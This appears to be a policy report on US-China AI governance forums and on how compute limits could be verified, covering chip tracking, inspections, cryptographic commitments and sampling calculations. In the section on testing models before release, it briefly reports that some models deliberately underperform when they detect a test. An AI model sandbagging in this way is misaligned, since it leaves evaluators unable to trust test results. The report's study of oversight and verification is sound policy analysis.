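In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals and write reports on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect laboratories or impose penalties.

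Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the only other vote against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China had supported both bodies from the start, and its 2025 action plan urged the UN to launch them early. The panel includes two Chinese members and, despite their government's opposition, two Americans.

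The US government fears that a panel of this kind will gradually turn into a regulator. That looks unlikely while the panel has no power to collect information from companies. But the fear has some grounds, since a scientific finding can become the basis for a later rule, as happened with the UN's climate panel.

### Declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of conferences on responsible military AI in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The United States also has its own political declaration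 on military AI, from 2023, which more than 50 countries have joined, though China has not.

The Seoul blueprint said that people should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, yet two months later Xi agreed on much the same principle with Biden in Lima. The blueprint also covered the systems that inform a nuclear decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself, and it contained other provisions that China might have disliked. Still, the sequence suggests that Beijing will sometimes accept in direct talks with Washington what it won't accept at a large conference.

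A group of government experts, including those from China and Western countries, has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a binding rule.

### China's action plan and its new organisation

China's own proposals favour the UN and developing countries. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, has 13 parts, several of which concern safety. These are more practical than most summit texts. Under the plan, countries would run safety tests on shared platforms, recognise one another's results and exchange information about threats. Open-source developers would also have safety guidelines.

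Concordia AI was unsure how much this would achieve. The plan came from the conference rather than the central government, and it names no agency to carry it out. Mutual recognition would also be hard to arrange while Chinese tests focus on forbidden content and European tests focus on catastrophic risks.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

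Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). None of the original signatories belonged to the G7 or the EU (The Business Times' *Waico*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). The conference that opened in Shanghai on 17 July drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations (Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026)), which means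 that many governments attended without joining the organisation.

WAICO's formal powers are modest. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that the agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras (2026)). WAICO has no separate inspectorate or scientific body. He thinks it could still produce legally binding principles for its members without a new treaty, and he asks how the UN could then leave it out of UN discussions of AI. WAICO could in this way influence rules that Americans care about, even though it has no American members.

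By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it the same month. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says it takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia.

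WAICO has apparently begun to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first "summit" in Beijing, although the Iranian speakers it names were officials, not leaders. They proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models. One of them also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a war in which 168 students at an Iranian school were killed. No American or Israeli was present to dispute this, and such speeches won't make Western governments keener to join.

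### What Xi offers and what Trump rejects

Xi addressed the Shanghai conference the day after the signing. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and proposed cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". He also objected to stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, an objection that The Business Times took as a reply to American policy.

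Later, at a summit in New Delhi of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. The Daily Jagran describes these as an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems. A free model that runs on a shared cloud is attractive to a health ministry with a small budget, even one with no interest in Chinese foreign policy.

The offer is in tension with some of what Chinese experts say about safety. In the document it presented in Paris, CnAISDA called for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". A community that spreads open weights makes this harder. Fu Ying, who announced CnAISDA, has argued that open-source models are safer in one respect because outsiders can find their problems more easily. Singer and his co-authors note that she was directly challenging Bengio, who warns that releasing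 ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Both have a point, and whether a given model is safe to release depends on what it can do. The BRICS proposal, as reported, sets no threshold above which a model would be too dangerous to share.

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". China's Foreign Ministry said he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because his administration objects to international bodies that might make rules for American companies but is willing to deal with Beijing directly. It also signed the non-binding New Delhi declaration.

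### Why China is outside the institutes' network

AI safety institutes have staff who test models, which summits can't do. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of these institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. Members compare methods and run joint testing exercises. In late 2025, they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

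China was not at the San Francisco meeting, partly because the network grew out of a statement that leaders made in Seoul at a session without China. Another reason is that China had no institute to send, which Elmgren and Guest discussed that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Several Chinese organisations wanted the role. According to Singer and colleagues, rival institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's institute.

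The idea had spread quickly among Chinese experts. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several of them responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as encouragement. In September Zeng Yi showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a Chinese research network much like an AI safety institute, but months passed without an announcement.

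CnAISDA appeared at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as a way for China to join international discussions after being left out of the network. The institute's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while its English name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the difference may be meant to please two audiences.

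### Whom CnAISDA speaks for

CnAISDA's members are universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. It is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. CnAISDA's leading figures include Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Both have warned publicly about catastrophic risks, so Western institutes would be talking to people who share many of their concerns.

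In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu Ying said the government supported CnAISDA, and an official of the state planning agency confirmed this in July 2025, but neither said which department was responsible for it. Singer and colleagues do not list DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba among its members. If a Western institute wanted one of those companies to fix a dangerous model, CnAISDA could pass on the request but could not order the company to act.

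Observers offer different explanations for China's choice of a network. Singer and colleagues think it let the government avoid picking one winner among competing institutions, and note that Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* suggests that Chinese research institutions may have lacked unified leadership on safety and that the government may not have settled its approach. These explanations are quite compatible, since a government that hasn't settled its approach has good reason not to pick a winner.

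CnAISDA's launch removed one obstacle to Chinese membership of the institutes' network but not the political ones. The United States was the network's first chair, and American officials worry that technical exchanges could improve Chinese models. The Beijing Academy of AI, one of CnAISDA's members, is on the US Entity List. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but American officials would need legal advice before sharing software or equipment with the academy.

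### Links that Washington lacks

Other governments have more room to work with China. Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singapore also belongs to the institutes' network and has held a regular dialogue with China on digital policy since 2024. It is probably the country best placed to pass testing methods between the two sides.

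Presidents Xi Jinping and Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024, and France then invited China to the Paris summit. The EU discussed AI with China in a high-level digital dialogue in September 2023. These contacts have continued while official American and Chinese talks on AI started and stopped.

These forums are of limited use for sharing confidential results. A joint declaration between China and France doesn't give the French government access to a Chinese laboratory's findings. Britain and Singapore can't give China confidential test results on American models without permission, which Washington would probably refuse. They can more easily share methods, such as how to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. CnAISDA's members and a few willing institutes could start by running the same published test on the same open-weight model and comparing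 their scores. They would learn whether a "dangerous" result in Beijing means the same as one in London, without any company having to reveal secrets.

### Shared rules or rival blocs

Supporters of large forums argue that rules made by two rich countries would lack legitimacy elsewhere. Countries that build no frontier models can still be harmed by them, as happened with South Korea's banks and Australia's Medicare website in 2026. The UN is the only one of these forums where those countries have a vote alongside China and the United States. Large meetings also let officials talk when a bilateral visit would be politically awkward.

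The sceptical view is that the United States and China each use the forums to gather supporters. India's World argues that Washington does this through trusted networks and conditional access, and Beijing through broad participation that encourages countries to adopt Chinese models, infrastructure and standards. It also explains that China prefers the UN, the larger forum, because developing countries are a majority there and winning them over helps China shape any rules agreed.

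A lot of evidence supports the sceptics. The testing network has no Chinese member and WAICO has no American one, so neither could set a rule that covered both countries' developers. The Business Times column argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI even without official authority. For example, if a country trains its officials to use Chinese models and runs those models on a shared cloud, Chinese technical standards become the convenient ones to write into law.

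But the division into blocs is far from complete. Brazil and Indonesia signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the WAICO agreement, and countries can get free training without taking sides. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, attributes the absence of European countries from WAICO to the EU's own approach to regulation, which is unlikely to fit with WAICO's, so loyalty to Washington may matter less than it seems. The EU also signed the Paris statement with China when the United States refused.

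The forums have therefore maintained contact but done little to restrain the most dangerous models. The scientific reports are the strongest argument for them, because Chinese, American and European experts worked on the same text while their governments disagreed. WAICO is harder to judge until it publishes guidelines. These could be useful outside the organisation if they cover hacking ability, biological misuse and loss of control in terms that a British or Singaporean institute could test, but if they deal mainly with access to Chinese technology, Western governments will have little reason to regret staying out.

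## Checking promises without giving away secrets

If China and the United States agreed to limit dangerous AI, each would worry that the other was cheating. Each would also worry about what foreign inspectors might learn, because a data centre that trains models may also handle commercial, intelligence or military work. Verification would have to detect cheating without exposing models, chip designs or military projects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this tension the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the main political obstacle to some AI agreements.

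### Which promises anyone could check

The two governments might promise to test models before release, to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, or not to train models above a compute limit.

The compute limit is the easiest of these to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building and a lot of electricity. But Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. They think verification would be possible after five years of serious effort, even if AI methods improve quickly and developers can spread training across many small sites.

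Tests before release are harder to check. An outsider has to know that the company tested the same model it released, and that it isn't using a more dangerous one internally. Some models also deliberately do worse when they detect a test. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that companies' self-reports can't replace outside checks. But neither country's law gives independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside a laboratory during training, according to an interview with the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but they work for one of the governments that would be making the promise.

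The nuclear promise is the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of work. Command systems are secret, and software is easy to change after an inspection. But neither leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so this promise relies less on inspection than a limit on training would.

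### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing ones and check what the known ones are doing.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. As China moves to domestic chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

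To trace existing chips, investigators can use sales records, building permits and company documents. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

A chip can also help to prove where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which a trusted server contacts the chip and times its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The paper proposes the check for export controls and suggests that AI agreements could use it later. Beijing would probably want a say in who runs the servers, given its earlier suspicions about Nvidia's H20.

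Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100 chips need. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help a little because data centres draw steady power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power.

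### Checking what the chips do

The simplest way to find out what a data centre is doing is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, the owner can switch those chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stay off. Inspections need little new technology, but they let foreigners into the places both governments most want to protect.

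Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a less intrusive system, and much of the later work builds on it. It would work roughly like this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights.
2. The developer keeps records that show how its training run produced those weights.
3. Inspectors retrieve snapshots from a sample of chips and check them against the records, for example by rerunning a short part of the training.
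4. Other inspectors monitor chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips outside the system.

Rerunning the training could give away secrets, because whoever does it needs the model and its data. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. While the developer trains its model, its computers produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short string calculated from the data. Changing the data would change the string, but nobody can work out the data from the string. The developer later sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, whose computers confirm that it matches the string. They then run the other side's secret tests and release only the results, so neither side sees the other's model or test questions.

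Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. Devices attached to a data centre's network could also produce them, and rivals would find these devices easier to trust because older factories could make them under joint supervision, whereas nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused work to develop and install. That seems optimistic, since they also say many questions about cost and large-scale use remain open. The idea has some support in China, where Dong has also recommended tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs.

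Inspectors can also talk to the staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would take a great personal risk, especially in China.

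| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply records | Who owns the chips | Usable now for most chips | Perhaps a million chips unaccounted for |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Can't show what the chips compute |
| Site inspections | Which chips are there, and whether they are on | Possible now if governments agree | Inspectors may learn other secrets |
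| Logging on the chip | What a chip has run | Some features exist, but cheats could probably get around them | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
| Network devices and power sensors | Whether activity matches the owner's declaration | Not yet proven | Needs new equipment in every data centre |
| Neutral data centre | Test results, without the model | Not yet built | Both sides must trust its hardware |
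| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Close to ready | Loyal staff may lie |

Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods because a cheat would have to get past all of them. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time.

### How many chips, and how many checks

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer secretly attempts one in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each of its chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100, but runs at 40% of that speed in practice. The number of chips it needs is

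10²⁶ ÷ (7,776,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 32,000.

Those chips would use about 32 megawatts, so a satellite would probably find the site if nobody had tried to hide it.

The developer might instead use chips that inspectors already know about. If 5% of a country's declared chips are doing undeclared work and inspectors pick chips at random, each check has a 95% chance of missing the undeclared work. The probability that *n* checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a violation.

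The result is nearly the same for 10,000 chips as for a million. That is convenient for a government with secrets to protect, because inspectors need to examine only a few dozen chips. But the number rises quickly if the cheating is on a smaller scale:

| Share of chips doing undeclared work | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a country with a million chips, 5% is 50,000, more than enough for the banned run. Even 1% could finish it in under ten months. Inspectors would therefore need to plan for about 300 checks and repeat them often enough to catch a run in progress. These figures also assume that a check never misses a chip being used for the banned run. If checks missed half of those chips, the 59 checks needed in the 5% case would rise to 119.

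### What weakens these results

The random checks cover only chips a government has declared. A million unaccounted-for chips could do about 30 of the banned runs at once. Most of these chips probably belong to many separate owners with nothing to hide, but inspectors couldn't prove it. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that if a state actively conceals its data centres, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

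A cheat who spread the same run over a year would need only about 7,900 chips, a cluster too small for satellites to detect reliably. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could also evade compute limits by training across many small sites, though at a higher cost.

As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a fixed limit lets through increasingly dangerous models. Governments could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. The table repeats the 90-day calculation for limits that laws or researchers have set.

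| Operations | Where the figure comes from | Chips needed | Could a satellite find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Two proposed international bans | 320,000 | Very probably |
| 10²⁶ | California's reporting law | 32,000 | Probably, unless somebody hides it |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act and one proposed ban | 3,200 | Doubtful |
| 10²⁴ | Proposed ban by the American group MIRI | 320 | No |
| 10²³ | MIRI's separate limit on post-training | 32 | No |

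Post-training is the work developers do on a model after its main training run, for example to improve its reasoning. It can add a lot of ability for relatively little computation. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with numerical compute limits, and only the one by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI includes a limit for post-training. Random checks would almost certainly miss 32 chips in a million. An agreement could require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, but inspectors would still have to find out about the change.

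Detecting a violation also helps little if it is too late to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The extra chips would let a secret project advance faster. In his example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months.

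Gan finds that the agreement can be sustained for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause. On these numbers, that would need much cheaper monitoring or other help, such as joint progress on safety.

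### What carries over from nuclear arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects sites, and uses cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for use on AI. Much of the basic approach carries over because chips, like uranium, are physical objects that governments can declare, count and guard.

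Inspectors can pick up traces of uranium with a swab, but a data centre leaves no similar traces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts can confirm nuclear measurements against objective standards, while no comparable method can show that an AI system will cause harm. Anyone who has a model's weights can also copy them, so destroying one copy does not prove that no others exist.

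War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* places AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. A big data centre is almost as visible as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to judge from outside as a fermenter's.

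The nuclear methods took decades to develop. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the Soviet Union and the United States couldn't agree on inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. New ways to verify missiles later helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible in 1987.

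Research on verifying frontier AI, by contrast, has attracted serious attention only since about 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Mauricio Baker, the lead author of the RAND survey of methods, has argued that with preparation, the problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. He may be right, but that preparation has barely started.

### Whether a modest agreement could work

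David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, is right that nobody today could reliably verify a deal to slow the most advanced AI development, but the research doesn't support his further claim that verification would be impossible. He rejects relying on Chinese promises about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

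A War on the Rocks article objects that better monitoring may also make spying easier. Even brief reports on chip use could, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with more powerful AI. The article therefore calls for systems that let the inspected country confirm exactly what inspectors collected and kept, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

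These objections matter less for a modest agreement. War on the Rocks describes one in which each country would announce large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. If one side secretly broke the agreement, the other would lose some warning time but would not have slowed its own work, so it could accept more doubt than under a pause. In the earlier example with 5% of chips doing undeclared work, 14 checks would give inspectors a slightly better than even chance of catching it. That might deter a government with little to gain from hiding a run. But a country that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to sign even this agreement.

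### What the governments have shown interest in

Officials have shown interest only in measures that need little verification, such as the incident channel and sharing test methods. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres.

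Asia Society expects that one to two years of work will produce a flexible set of arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. China would also need a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI, and it does not yet have one.

Researchers are further ahead than officials. On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They propose turning broad goals into claims both sides can check, and developing the methods in ways both can trust. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) urges the US government to speed up work on verification technology while extending its lead over China.

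Governments could take some steps before reaching any agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. A government that did this now could admit inspectors later with less risk to its other secrets.
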